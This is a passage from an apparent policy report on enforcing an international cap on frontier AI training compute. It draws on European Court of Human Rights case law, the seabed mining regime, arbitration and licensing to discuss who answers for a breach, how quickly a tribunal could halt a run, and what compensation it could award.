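The "non-governmental organisations" that can complain under Article 34 include businesses, even foreign ones. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Business and Human Rights* (2026) cites complaints by a company registered in Panama about the length of a lawsuit in Romania, and by an American company about European patent proceedings.

Public bodies can't use Article 34, so a city council can't sue its own government. State-owned companies are harder to classify. The Court looks at whether ordinary company law governs the business, whether it has public powers or a monopoly, and how closely the government controls it. Iran's national shipping line was independent enough to bring a case against Turkey, but a Slovenian state-owned bank was not independent enough to sue Croatia. Slovenia then brought its own case against Croatia under Article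 33. The Court rejected it because a state cannot use an inter-state case to pursue the claims of a company that could not have applied in its own name, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Practical guide on admissibility criteria* (2026).

An AI tribunal would need a similar test for the opposite purpose. Some developers may belong to governments or take orders from them, and drafters will want to treat those developers' actions as acts of the state.

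### Google as an applicant

These rules favour companies, which can sue under them but can't be sued. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), four companies from the Google group complained about two sets of Russian penalties. One set followed Google LLC's refusal to remove YouTube videos, including some by the opposition politician Alexei Navalny and independent reporting on the invasion of Ukraine. A Moscow magistrate fined the company about €87 million and later about €360 million.

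The other dispute concerned Tsargrad, a Russian television channel. Google suspended its accounts in July 2020 because the channel's owner was under US sanctions. A Moscow court held that foreign sanctions could not apply in Russia and ordered Google to restore the accounts, with a daily penalty that doubled every week. Other Russian channels brought similar claims. By September 2022 the penalties came to more than 16 trillion US dollars by Google's calculation, several times the size of the Russian economy.

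The Court ruled unanimously for Google in July 2025. It found violations of the right to a fair trial and of freedom of expression, which protects profit-making companies as well as people. The Russian magistrate had calculated the €87 million fine from the revenue of several Google companies, so it came to about 180 times Google LLC's own revenue in Russia. A bailiff then collected it from the group's Russian subsidiary. In its fair trial finding, the Court objected that the Russian courts had given no adequate reason for making one company pay for another, though it did not rule that this is never allowed. AI developers are also groups of companies, in which one may own the chips, another employ the researchers and a third hold the model, so an AI agreement should specify in advance which of them answer for the others.

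The Russian subsidiary had gone bankrupt by the time of the judgment. The Court examined its complaint anyway, since a government could otherwise end a case by destroying the applicant. Google asked for no money and probably would not have received any. Russia took no part in the proceedings and does not co-operate with the Committee of Ministers. According to the Council of Europe, it owes more than €3 billion in unpaid awards and interest.

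If drafters copied Article 34 unchanged, Company B could sue State A for enforcing the cap too harshly, but no one could sue B for exceeding it. B might have an arguable case. Muraca (2026), in *Recommender systems, platform power and the case Google LLC and others*, warns that the Court's reasoning, though used against Russia, could weaken protection against platform power in liberal democracies. Judge Darian Pavli tried to limit that risk in a separate opinion, writing that states may in principle impose duties of care on major platforms but may not force them to censor protected speech. A compute cap does not regulate what a model may say, so B would probably have to rely on its property rights.

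### Answering for what private parties do

The European Court of Human Rights tells applicants that a violation must be the respondent state's own act or attributable to it in some way, so the Court reaches private conduct indirectly. A state must respect rights itself, and it also has what lawyers call a positive obligation to take reasonable steps to stop others from endangering them. In *López Ostra v. Spain* (1994), a private tannery-waste treatment plant had operated without a licence twelve metres from a woman's home. Spain lost the case because the authorities had failed to protect her.

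Unlike that plant, which was a single building with a known owner, the waste in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) came from thousands of places, and much of it belonged to criminals. For decades criminal groups, businesses and ordinary residents illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires, an area around Naples and Caserta with 90 municipalities and about 2.9 million people. Some of it was hazardous industrial waste from northern Italy, and its producers saved money by not disposing of it lawfully. Traffickers tipped it into quarries, buried it under farmland that stayed in use, and mixed some of it into compost.

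In 1996 a parliamentary inquiry reported that the Italian authorities had known about the dumping since at least 1988. An informer from one of the criminal groups described the burials to Parliament in 1997, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013. Investigators counted about 980 illegal dump sites between 2000 and 2002, and studies published in 2004 found raised cancer mortality nearby. In 2011 the US Navy, which has a base in the area, issued precautions for its personnel. Italy did not adopt a general measure to map the contamination until December 2013, and did not create a proper set of serious criminal offences for illegal dumping until 2015.

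On 30 January 2025 the Court found that Italy had violated the right to life. It asked whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and imminent risk to life, and whether they had then done all that could have been required of them. The Italian government argued that no applicant had proved that the pollution caused a particular illness. The judges did not require such proof, because Italy had a duty to investigate the danger and a state should not benefit from ignorance that results from its own failure to investigate. Italy could choose its methods, but it had to show that it had acted promptly and in a coordinated way. The government relied almost entirely on measures taken after 2013 and described only seven sets of criminal proceedings.

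Thirty-six similar applications, from about 4,700 people, were waiting. The Court therefore gave a pilot judgment, a procedure in which it decides one case, identifies the underlying problem and usually suspends the others while the state fixes it. Italy had two years from the date the judgment became final to produce a single strategy with a timetable and resources, create a public website with all the relevant information, and set up an independent body to monitor the work. The body had to include people with no institutional ties to the state, and Italy had to publish its findings. The judges postponed deciding on compensation for the applicants' suffering until after the deadline.

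The Committee of Ministers first examined Italy's response in detail in March 2026. It welcomed the strategy and the appointment of a special commissioner, as the Council of Europe's *‘Terra dei Fuochi’ pollution case* reports. But Italy had given the monitoring to its environmental research institute, ISPRA, and the Committee said the monitors should include people with no state affiliation. Illegal dumping and burning continued, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe*, although Italy had raised the penalties in 2025. Local campaigners were more critical than the Committee. A year after the judgment, L'Indipendente's *Terra dei Fuochi* (2026) reported that the work had not properly started and lacked money. Italy must send the Committee an update by 15 December 2026, and the Committee will return to the case in March 2027.

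A tribunal that used this approach could hold State A responsible without proving that it ordered the training run or even knew about it. It also makes sense for the state to have to show that it was diligent, because State A has the regulator's files and other governments don't. However, the judges accepted that the risk in Campania was imminent largely because the applicants had lived for years in municipalities that the state itself had listed as polluted. The danger from Company B's model isn't tied to where people live, so an AI agreement would have to impose the duty to regulate directly, without making anyone show that the model threatens them in particular.

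### Who should complain about an AI breach

The Court limits when campaign groups can complain, even about a danger that affects everybody. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it rejected applications from several associations because the pollution had not directly affected them as organisations and they had no standing to act for their members. A year earlier, it had relaxed its rules for associations in a case about Swiss climate policy, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), but it refused to extend that exception beyond climate change.

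Other states should have the right to bring the case against State A, but governments dislike accusing a powerful partner in public, for much the same reasons that they don't demand challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty. European Union law has a better arrangement, in which the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice on its own initiative, as it did over waste in Campania. By the time the applicants in *Cannavacciuolo* won, Italy had been subject to a daily EU penalty since 2015 for failing to build enough treatment capacity.

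An AI inspectorate should have the same power. It would already hold the evidence, and it could file a case without any government having to take the blame for starting one. But if inspectors also acted as prosecutors, State A might be less willing to let them in. Putting the lawyers who decide whether to sue in a separate office from the engineers who count chips would reduce this problem, though State A would probably still object.

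### Four ways to make an AI company answer

Drafters could hold only states responsible, make companies answer directly to the international body, bind companies by contract, or have states license companies and let the body review the licensing.

The Strasbourg system holds only states responsible, which is the simplest approach. Governments are used to treaties of this kind, and State A can cut off a data centre's electricity or seize its chips. But a judgment against State A does not bind Company B. State A may have to pass a law or win a case at home before B has to do anything, and B can keep using the model in the meantime. If the body orders State A to pay, State A's taxpayers bear the cost of a breach that benefited B's shareholders, unless the state recovers the money. The approach also depends on State A being stronger than B, which is doubtful if B has put its data centres in a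 small country that relies on them for revenue.

The law of the sea can bind companies directly. A company that wants to look for minerals on the international seabed needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica. By signing, it accepts the Authority's control. Disputes can go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a panel of eleven judges within the law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, where a company can sue or be sued. Member states must enforce the Chamber's decisions as they would those of their own highest courts.

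The sponsoring state answers as well, but only for its own failings. In its first ruling, an advisory opinion of 1 February 2011, the Chamber explained that a sponsor must do its utmost to make its company comply, but does not guarantee that it will. The sponsor needs laws and enforcement; a contract with the company is not enough. Riskier activities call for greater diligence. The judges held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, because companies would otherwise register wherever the standard was lowest. They also acknowledged that victims may get nothing if a company causes damage it cannot pay for and its sponsor was diligent, and they suggested a trust fund to cover such cases.

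An AI version would bind Company B from the start and give it a chance to defend itself. But B needs an international contract less than a mining company does. No state owns the deep seabed, so a miner needs the Authority's permission to have a secure claim, while B's data centre is in State A and needs only State A's permission. Even mining companies can try to bypass the Authority. The United States never joined the law of the sea convention, and in April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company applied to the US government for a permit to mine the international seabed, although its sister companies held contracts with the Authority. The American and Chinese governments would also have to let foreign judges give orders to some of their most strategically important companies, and it is hard to imagine either agreeing to that soon.

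Companies can bind themselves by contract without waiting for governments to act. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to independent factory inspections, to making their suppliers carry out repairs, and to binding arbitration of disputes that could not be settled otherwise. In 2016 the unions brought claims against two brands, whose names remain secret, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards by the deadlines or helped to make the repairs affordable. Both brands settled, one on confidential terms. In January 2018 the other agreed to pay $2.3 million, with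 $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a fund to support workers.

The Accord worked partly because the unions had a strong reason to sue and the brands had a reputation to protect. An AI contract would also need a counterparty with a strong reason to sue, and the inspectorate is the obvious candidate. Courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce foreign arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty, so B could not easily avoid paying by keeping its money at home. But a company that expects to break the cap won't sign. Arbitrators are also better at ordering payment than at making a company give up a model, and a settlement like the second brand's would matter little to a frontier developer.

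Licensing leaves direct control of companies with their own governments. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how licensing might develop. At first developers would only notify their government before a frontier training run. Later they might have to submit a structured case that the run was acceptably safe and wait for approval, as operators of rocket launches do. An international agency would monitor and certify the national regimes, and countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. The chip restriction would give states a reason to join, and the agency would review a handful of regulators rather than license companies itself.

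The United States already has parts of a licensing regime, though Congress did not design them as one. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. A government that can get a model withdrawn cannot easily claim to have no power over its AI developers. But an international body can only review licensing decisions if the government explains them, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

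American states have passed more conventional laws. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting time to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three laws requires developers to get permission before training a model, so if the US joined an agreement with a cap, it would still need a federal law.

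Licensing seems the best basis for an agreement, because it uses the state's power over the company and gives the international body something concrete to examine. Licensing would fail, however, if the body looked only at laws and procedures. The Committee of Ministers could welcome Italy's strategy while people were still burning waste in Campania, and State A could similarly have an excellent licensing statute that nobody applied to Company B. The reviewers therefore also need to check some individual training runs.

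### When the state and the company are at odds

Suppose State A has good laws and competent regulators, but company B deceives them with forged logs. Under the Strasbourg test, State A has not committed a violation, because it has done all that could be required of it. Nobody would answer for the breach unless B answered to the body directly, and the model would still exist. Drafters could make State A strictly liable for every breach in its territory, but that would punish careful governments along with careless ones and give them less reason to report what they find. It would be better to require State A to secure the model and stop its use whether or not it was at fault. Its diligence would affect only whether it had broken the agreement and how much it paid. B would face penalties under its licence in either case.

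The position is different if State A ordered the run, or found out about it and helped to hide it. International law already treats conduct that a state instructs or directs as the state's own, so State A would answer for the whole breach and could not defend itself by pointing to its regulations. Italy's long secrecy over the informer's evidence shows that a state can conceal a wrong that no one ordered.

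B's position is harder to judge. If government orders were a complete defence, any state could protect its developers by issuing one. If they were no defence, B's managers could be imprisoned at home for refusing an order, or face ruinous penalties abroad for obeying it. A reasonable compromise would be to reduce B's penalty if the company told the inspectorate about the order as soon as it safely could. Few companies in an authoritarian state would dare to report an order, but the rule might still matter for a developer with staff and assets in several countries.

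Sometimes the law of State A will forbid what the agreement requires. Google faced a conflict like this when it was ordered in Russia to restore Tsargrad's accounts, which it had suspended because of American sanctions. Competition law could create a similar conflict in AI. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If an AI agreement required developers to coordinate the timing of their training runs, a company could be sued at home for complying.

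Under treaty law, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, and a federal government also answers for its regions, so the US government could not blame California or New York. State A would therefore have to change the law, and the body should not penalise B for obeying it in the meantime. A formal antitrust exemption might be difficult to get. For *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about such an exemption in November 2026, and most opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Drafters can avoid much of the difficulty by having each government set the limits and give the orders, so that competitors never have to agree on anything among themselves.

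Companies also make promises that no government has required. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, the evaluation group, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, including METR. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The nearest duty in the three American state laws is the Illinois audit, which doesn't begin until 2028.

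Suppose B had promised to stay below 10^26 operations when the agreement's cap was 10^27, and then trained a model with 5 × 10^26. B would have broken its promise without breaching the agreement, so State A would not have to answer for it. An international body that punished companies for breaking such promises would encourage them to promise less. If B wants others to rely on its promise, it can put the promise into a contract with an arbitration clause.

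Embedded evaluators might be the first outsiders to learn that B has broken the cap. The agreement should let them report that to the inspectorate, and a licence could forbid B from stopping them. Requiring them to report everything else they see would be unwise, because companies give them access voluntarily and would probably withdraw it if they saw the evaluators as government informants.

### The respondent in the example case

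The inspectorate should bring the case over the 3 × 10^27 run against State A, because only State A can change its licensing law and only its officials can enter the building without B's consent. B should be a second respondent, under a licence in which it accepted the body's jurisdiction over large training runs. The licence should cover the company that operated the chips and every company in the group that holds a copy of the model, which avoids the problem of the unexplained link between Google LLC and its Russian subsidiary. If the parties to the agreement refuse to let foreign judges bind their companies, B should still have the right to be heard, and State A will have to enforce the judgment against B.

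State A would have trouble proving its diligence. By day 60 of the 120-day run, B had used 17.4 million chip-days, 50% more than a model at the cap requires. A regulator that received monthly accounts of how the chips were used would have had two months to ask questions and stop the run. If it never asked for accounts, it would have failed in its duty to regulate, whatever it knew about B's plans. State A's best defence would be that B forged the accounts well enough to fool a competent inspector. If the judges believed that, State A would not be blamed for the breach, but it would still have to send someone to secure the model.

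## Reaching a binding judgment quickly enough

The case against State A and Company B can now go to the judges. B's run lasts 120 days, but international courts usually take years. The delay would matter less if the eventual judgment could remedy all the harm.

### What a state must do when it loses

When the Court finds a violation, Article 46(1) obliges the state under international law to end the breach and repair its consequences. The Court cannot itself annul a law or cancel a licence, and it has no jurisdiction even to order a new trial, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 46 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024). Lawyers therefore call its judgments essentially declaratory, meaning that they establish the breach and leave the remedy to the state. Unlike a national constitutional court that can strike down a statute, the Strasbourg Court relies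 on states to carry out its judgments. They don't always do so, as Türkiye's continued imprisonment of the businessman Osman Kavala shows.

The state's choice is limited because it must restore the situation that existed before the breach, unless that is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. For Company B, restoration would mean deleting the model. That is possible if B still controls every copy, but State A would certainly argue that destroying an expensive model that has hurt nobody would be disproportionate. Drafters can prevent that argument by requiring states in the agreement to seal or delete any model trained above the cap, whatever it cost.

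The Court has become more specific about remedies since 2004. In *Assanidze v. Georgia* that year, a man was still in custody three years after his country's supreme court had acquitted him. Release was the only remedy that made sense, so the judges told Georgia to free him as soon as possible. In May 2004 the Committee of Ministers asked the Court to identify the systemic problems behind violations, and the first pilot judgment, *Broniowski v. Poland*, came a month later. Poland had promised compensation to people who lost property when its eastern border moved after the Second World War, but had left almost no land available for this. The judges told Poland to fix the problem for all of the nearly 80,000 people with such claims.

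Pilot judgments have become more detailed since then, as the one against Italy over the waste in Campania shows, but the judges still vary in how strict they are about timing. They set the United Kingdom a timetable on prisoners' voting rights because it had ignored an earlier judgment. On prison conditions, they asked Hungary to act as soon as possible and gave Romania six months to produce its own timetable. These instructions don't bind the state in the same way as the finding of a violation, and they can fail. Ukraine never solved the problem behind a pilot judgment about the state's failure to pay court awards, and in 2017 the Court struck out more than 12,000 similar cases and left them to the Committee of Ministers.

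In the Swiss climate case, the judges declined to prescribe detailed measures because the subject was too complex. The remedy for a forbidden training run is much simpler than a climate policy. An AI tribunal could order State A to stop all use of the model, list every copy and seal the files, and the agreement could make those orders as binding as the finding of a breach. A pilot judgment with a deadline would suit the other half of the problem, State A's licensing law.

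### How long judgment takes

Applicants to Strasbourg must first exhaust the remedies in their own country, and this alone can take years. John Catt waited about nine years from his first request to the police until the judgment in his case became final.

A single judge can reject an application that is clearly inadmissible. Three-judge committees handle cases covered by settled case law, and chambers of seven judges take most of the rest. The Court sends a serious application to the government for a reply, and usually decides admissibility and merits together. After a chamber judgment, either side has three months to ask for a rehearing by the 17-judge Grand Chamber. The judgment is not final until that time has passed or a panel has refused the request. The panel accepted only four cases in 2025.

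The European Court of Human Rights decided 38,573 applications in 2025, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Single judges disposed of 27,488 of them, and only 7,011 ended in a judgment. Another 53,450 applications were pending at the end of the year. That was the lowest number for about twenty years, but nearly half of them were still waiting for a chamber or committee to look at them for the first time.

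The Court's record with "impact" cases, whose results may change a country's law or settle a significant legal question, is the best guide to how long an important AI case might take. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the average time to examine one as 28 months, down from 64, with a target of 18. These figures do not include the years spent in domestic courts.

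Cases between states can take far longer. The oldest applications in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* date from 2014, and the Grand Chamber gave judgment in July 2025, putting off the question of compensation. About 8,300 individual applications arise from this and other conflicts, and the Court generally leaves such applications until it has decided the inter-state case.

An AI tribunal should be faster. The inspectorate would not have to go through State A's courts first, the tribunal would have few cases, and the evidence would be reasonably well organised. The EU's Court of Justice, which is much busier than an AI tribunal would be, took an average of 16.7 months per case in 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judicial statistics 2025*, 2026). But State A would contest every measurement, and the judges would be interpreting the agreement for the first time. If they took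 as long as Strasbourg does over an impact case, and a larger bench then reheard the case, a fair guess for a binding judgment would be three years.

### Interim measures

The Court can also act within days. Rule 39 of its rules lets it order a state to do or not do something while a case is pending. It uses this power only where there is an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a Convention right, meaning harm that neither money nor a later correction could repair. The typical applicant is about to be deported to a country where they may face torture. Applicants cannot use the rule to stop a demolition or an insolvency, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Interim measures* (2024). Duty judges, who are senior judges on call, decide most requests. The state cannot appeal, but it can ask for reconsideration if it has new information.

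The judges use the power sparingly. In 2025 they granted 222 requests and refused 495, while nearly 2,000 others fell outside the rule. More than half of the measures granted, 114, were against Poland, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Rule 39 requests listed by respondent State*.

When the judges do act, they can be very quick. Ukraine asked for interim measures on 28 February 2022, four days after the Russian invasion, and the Court granted them within a day, according to Verfassungsblog's *Strasbourg Has No Chance and Uses It* (2022). It told Russia to refrain from attacking civilians, homes, schools and hospitals. The International Court of Justice in The Hague took two months to decide a similar request from Georgia and three months to decide one from Ukraine. But Völkerrechtsblog's *Interim Measures in Inter-State Proceedings* points out that the judges in The Hague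 often give extensive reasons, while Strasbourg gives few or none. Under an AI agreement, a government ordered to shut down a data centre will want to know the reasons.

The Convention does not mention interim measures, and the Court did not treat them as binding until 2005, when it decided *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey*. Turkey had extradited two members of an Uzbek opposition party after the Court had told it to wait. The Grand Chamber held that this violated Article 34, because the extradition had prevented it from examining the men's complaints properly. In 2009 it added that a state may not decide for itself whether the risk of harm is real.

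*Kondrulin v. Russia* (2016) is closer to what an AI tribunal might face. The Court had asked for independent doctors to examine a prisoner with terminal cancer, but the Russian government sent its own assessment instead. The prisoner died a few months later, and the Court found a violation because Russia had frustrated the purpose of the interim measure. State A might similarly offer its own regulator's report on B's data centre in place of an inspection. An AI agreement should rule that out and include an express duty to obey interim orders, so that judges don't have to infer one from another article.

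Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often states comply with interim measures, since a state that complies gives the judges nothing to rule on. The European Court of Human Rights lists more than fifty judgments since 2005 in which a state had failed to comply, and the states include France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom as well as Russia. This is a modest number compared with the thousands of measures granted, but many failures will never have reached a judgment.

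Some states comply late. In 2023 the Court granted 1,297 requests for interim measures against Belgium, nearly all from asylum seekers whom the authorities had left without housing. In April 2026 it ruled in one such case that Belgium had taken unreasonably long to carry out the measures. The applicants had waited between 67 and 262 days after their Belgian court orders became final, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 2/26* (2026), a bulletin from an association of administrative courts. If State A took that long to comply, B could finish its run in the meantime.

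Russia ignored the interim measures of March 2022. Csúri's *ECtHR Expansion of Interim Measures Regarding Russian Military Action in Ukraine* describes how the Court repeated and widened them on 1 April. More than three years later, the Council of Europe reports, the Committee of Ministers was still urging Russia to refrain from attacking civilians. Interim measures were very unlikely to stop an invasion, and they probably won't stop a government that has decided to win an AI race whatever the consequences.

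A government may also be willing to comply but unable to. In March 2026 the Polish parliament elected six judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, and the president refused to swear in four of them. The four applied to the Strasbourg court on 30 April, and by 6 May it had told Poland not to hinder them from taking up their posts, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash News CEDH No 3/26* (2026). The Polish government welcomed the measure. Notes from Poland's *European court orders Polish constitutional tribunal to accept judges rejected by president* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Tribunal, whose chief justice is aligned with the opposition, replied that the Court had no authority in the matter. A week later the Tribunal effectively endorsed the president's refusal in a ruling, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges*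 (2026). An AI agreement should therefore require each party, before the agreement takes effect, to pass a law giving a named official the power to cut a data centre's electricity on the order of the agreement's tribunal.

### The example case on a calendar

Suppose the inspectorate notices on day 60 that B's accounts don't add up, asks for a temporary halt at once, and files its full case when the run ends.

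| Time since the run began | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 40 | B passes the cap of 10^27 operations |
| Day 60 | B reaches 1.5 × 10^27, and the inspectorate asks for a halt |
| Day 66 | A halt, if the judges take six days, as in the Polish case |
| Day 120 | B finishes at 3 × 10^27 |
| Day 143 | A halt, if the judge takes 83 days, as an EU judge did in 2021 |
| Month 21 | Judgment, at the EU court's average speed |
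| Month 32 | Judgment, at Strasbourg's average for impact cases |
| Month 40 | Judgment, three years after the run ended |

Even the fastest of these judgments comes well over a year after B has its model. B could also build a data centre faster than a court could decide a case about it. The quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*), so B could have a forbidden model about eight months after starting to build.

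In the three years before judgment, other companies might lawfully train several models as good as B's. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Over three years that compounds to about 2,200-fold, so work that cost $1,000 with B's model on the day it was finished would cost about 46 cents on the day of the judgment. This is an extrapolation, and it concerns the price of using models rather than training them. But training gets cheaper too. If the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, a competitor could match B's model within the cap after one year, and after three years would need about 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

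The judgment would still be worth having. It would stop B from using or selling the model, provided that nobody had published or stolen the file. It would also settle points the drafters left open, such as how to count operations when one model starts from another, which would make every later case quicker. And it might deter the next developer, if the cost of losing exceeds the value of having the model for three years.

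However, the judges could not take back what B's researchers had learned from the run, or undo three years of sales. They could not easily deal with newer models that B had trained on the forbidden model's answers or built faster with its help. If someone had used the model to attack a power grid in the meantime, the judgment would only establish who was to blame. For a dangerous model, most of the value of enforcement therefore comes from acting in the 80 days between B passing the cap and finishing the run.

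### Who may order a temporary halt

The EU has already tried, and failed, to halt an industrial operation by judicial order. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over the Turów lignite mine, whose licence Poland had extended without the required environmental assessment. On 21 May the vice-president of the EU's Court of Justice, sitting alone, ordered Poland to stop mining there immediately. Poland kept mining, and in September the same judge imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, which had reached about €68.5 million when the two countries settled in February 2022. The European Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. In May 2026 Poland sued to get it back, complaining among other things that it could not appeal against either order.

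Verfassungsblog's *Poland Tests EU Law Again* (2026) criticises the procedure, though it does not excuse Poland's refusal. The judge gave only a few paragraphs to whether a complete halt was appropriate, and sitting alone did not save time. The two orders took 83 and 105 days, while panels of several Strasbourg judges have granted measures in cases between states within one day. An AI tribunal can therefore use a panel and still act quickly.

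A workable fast track might have three stages, each with more judges and stronger evidence than the one before.

| Order | Who makes it | Evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pause | Head of the inspectorate | Unexplained chip time near what a model at the cap needs, or a refusal to admit inspectors | After 72 hours |
| Temporary halt | Three duty judges | The same, confirmed by an independent source | After 14 days |
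| Extended halt | Seven judges, after a hearing | Breach more likely than not | At judgment, or after six months |

Only the inspectorate should be able to request a halt. A rival government would gain from stopping a lawful run for two weeks, so it should have to take its suspicions to the inspectorate. No judge on the panel should come from State A or from a country whose companies compete closely with B. This may be hard to arrange if few countries have such companies.

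The Strasbourg test would need to change for AI, because no identifiable person faces irreparable harm from B's run. The agreement could treat completing a model above the cap as irreparable, since B's researchers would still know how they trained it. The judges would then only have to decide whether B was about to complete such a model.

If 8.7 million unexplained chip-days were enough to trigger a pause, the inspectorate could act on day 30, ten days before the breach. That is three quarters of the chip-days a model at the cap needs. The inspectorate would need weekly accounts from B, since monthly ones might arrive too late. The judges could confirm the figure with power readings, network traffic or an engineer's testimony. A report from a foreign intelligence service could justify a visit, but it shouldn't be enough for a halt if B is not allowed to see it and reply.

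The order should be as narrow as possible. Developers save copies of a model throughout training because chips often fail, so B can stop and later resume from the last copy without losing much work. Inspectors would seal that copy and the logs, and B could go on using the chips for customers and registered runs. If B had already finished training, the judges would forbid any use or copying of the model. They should give short reasons with the order and full ones if they extend it. The six-month limit on an extended halt would force the tribunal to hurry, but the time should stop running whenever State A withholds evidence. Otherwise, State A could wait for the order to lapse.

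All this depends on State A obeying the order. Finke describes proposals under which the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop development by withholding its key. The tribunal's order could then take effect without State A's help. But Finke assumes the parties will not have such a system and will comply mainly to protect their reputations. Drafters should assume the same for now.

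### The cost of a mistaken halt

Sometimes the unexplained chip time will have an innocent explanation, such as bad records. Stopping 290,000 chips for 14 days would then waste 97.4 million chip-hours, or about $244 million at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour. The true loss could be well below that if B finds other work for the chips, or above it if a competitor releases its model first.

Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because B's cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^25 operations a day. If the judges wait 14 days after day 60, B adds 3.5 × 10^26 operations, more than a third of the cap, and if they wait 60 days, B finishes.

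To weigh the two risks, the judges can let p be the probability that B is breaking the cap and L the loss that other countries would suffer if B finished. A halt is worth ordering when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × $244 million. L therefore has to exceed $244 million if p is one half, about $2.2 billion if p is one in ten, and about $24 billion if p is one in a hundred. Governments that signed an agreement because they feared a catastrophe presumably think L is much larger than any of these figures, so they should accept a fair number of mistaken halts.

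The calculation assumes that a halt prevents the loss, but it might not. A guilty government is more likely than an innocent one to ignore the order, so the burden would fall mostly on honest governments while some of the cheats finished their runs. Frequent false alarms would also make governments less willing to obey the next order. I would not want the judges to act on a probability of one in a hundred, even if the calculation supports it.

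B should get compensation for a mistaken halt if it kept honest records and admitted the inspectors promptly, but it should bear the loss if its own poor records caused the suspicion. The inspectorate could not pay the $244 million compensation from its own budget, because that is nearly five times the yearly cost of a hundred inspectors on industry salaries. Having to pay might also deter it from asking for halts at all. A small levy on registered training runs could finance a common fund instead. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a run at the cap costs about $700 million, so a levy of 1% on 35 such runs would cover one mistaken halt.

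## Setting compensation and other money remedies

After ruling against State A and Company B, the judges have to decide who pays, how much, and to whom. For decades, the Court has awarded fairly small sums to people who have suffered, and its member states usually pay them. An AI tribunal would more often face a breach that has made someone a lot of money but has not yet hurt anyone.

### What Article 41 covers

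The injured party under Article 41 is normally the person whose rights the state violated, or a close relative if that person has died. The Council of Europe divides awards into three kinds. Pecuniary damage is financial loss, such as lost earnings or a confiscated house. Non-pecuniary damage is suffering, such as fear or humiliation. Costs and expenses are mostly lawyers' bills, and John Catt's €27,000 was an award of this kind.

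*Non-Pecuniary Damages before the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), by the legal scholar Veronika Fikfak, explains that the judges seldom send a winning applicant back to the domestic courts for compensation, so the condition that the state's own law cannot fully repair the harm hardly matters any more. Applicants do have to ask for money, and those who forget almost never get any.

The state usually has three months to pay from the day the judgment becomes final. After that it owes interest at the European Central Bank's marginal lending rate plus three percentage points. The interest makes up for the delay but does little to punish it.

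The Court rejects claims for punitive damages, which make a wrongdoer pay more than the harm it caused, to punish it and discourage others. International law generally does not recognise them either. In 2012 the United Kingdom suggested a financial penalty for states whose failure to carry out a judgment led to many repeat applications, but the other governments did not adopt the idea.

Pinto de Albuquerque and van Aaken argue in *Punitive damages in Strasbourg* (2018) that the Court implicitly punishes states, and that it should, because extra damages give states a reason to obey where enforcement is weak. They draw on *Cyprus v. Turkey*, in which the Court ordered Turkey in 2014 to pay €90 million over its conduct in northern Cyprus after the 1974 invasion. Of this, €30 million was for the relatives of missing people and €60 million for Greek Cypriots who had stayed in the Karpas peninsula.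 Nobody had established how many people in Karpas were victims, or who they were. Pinto de Albuquerque, a judge in the case, called the award flagrantly punitive. The majority did not describe it that way, and told Cyprus to pass the money on to the victims. Turkey had still not paid ten years later.

### How the judges choose a figure

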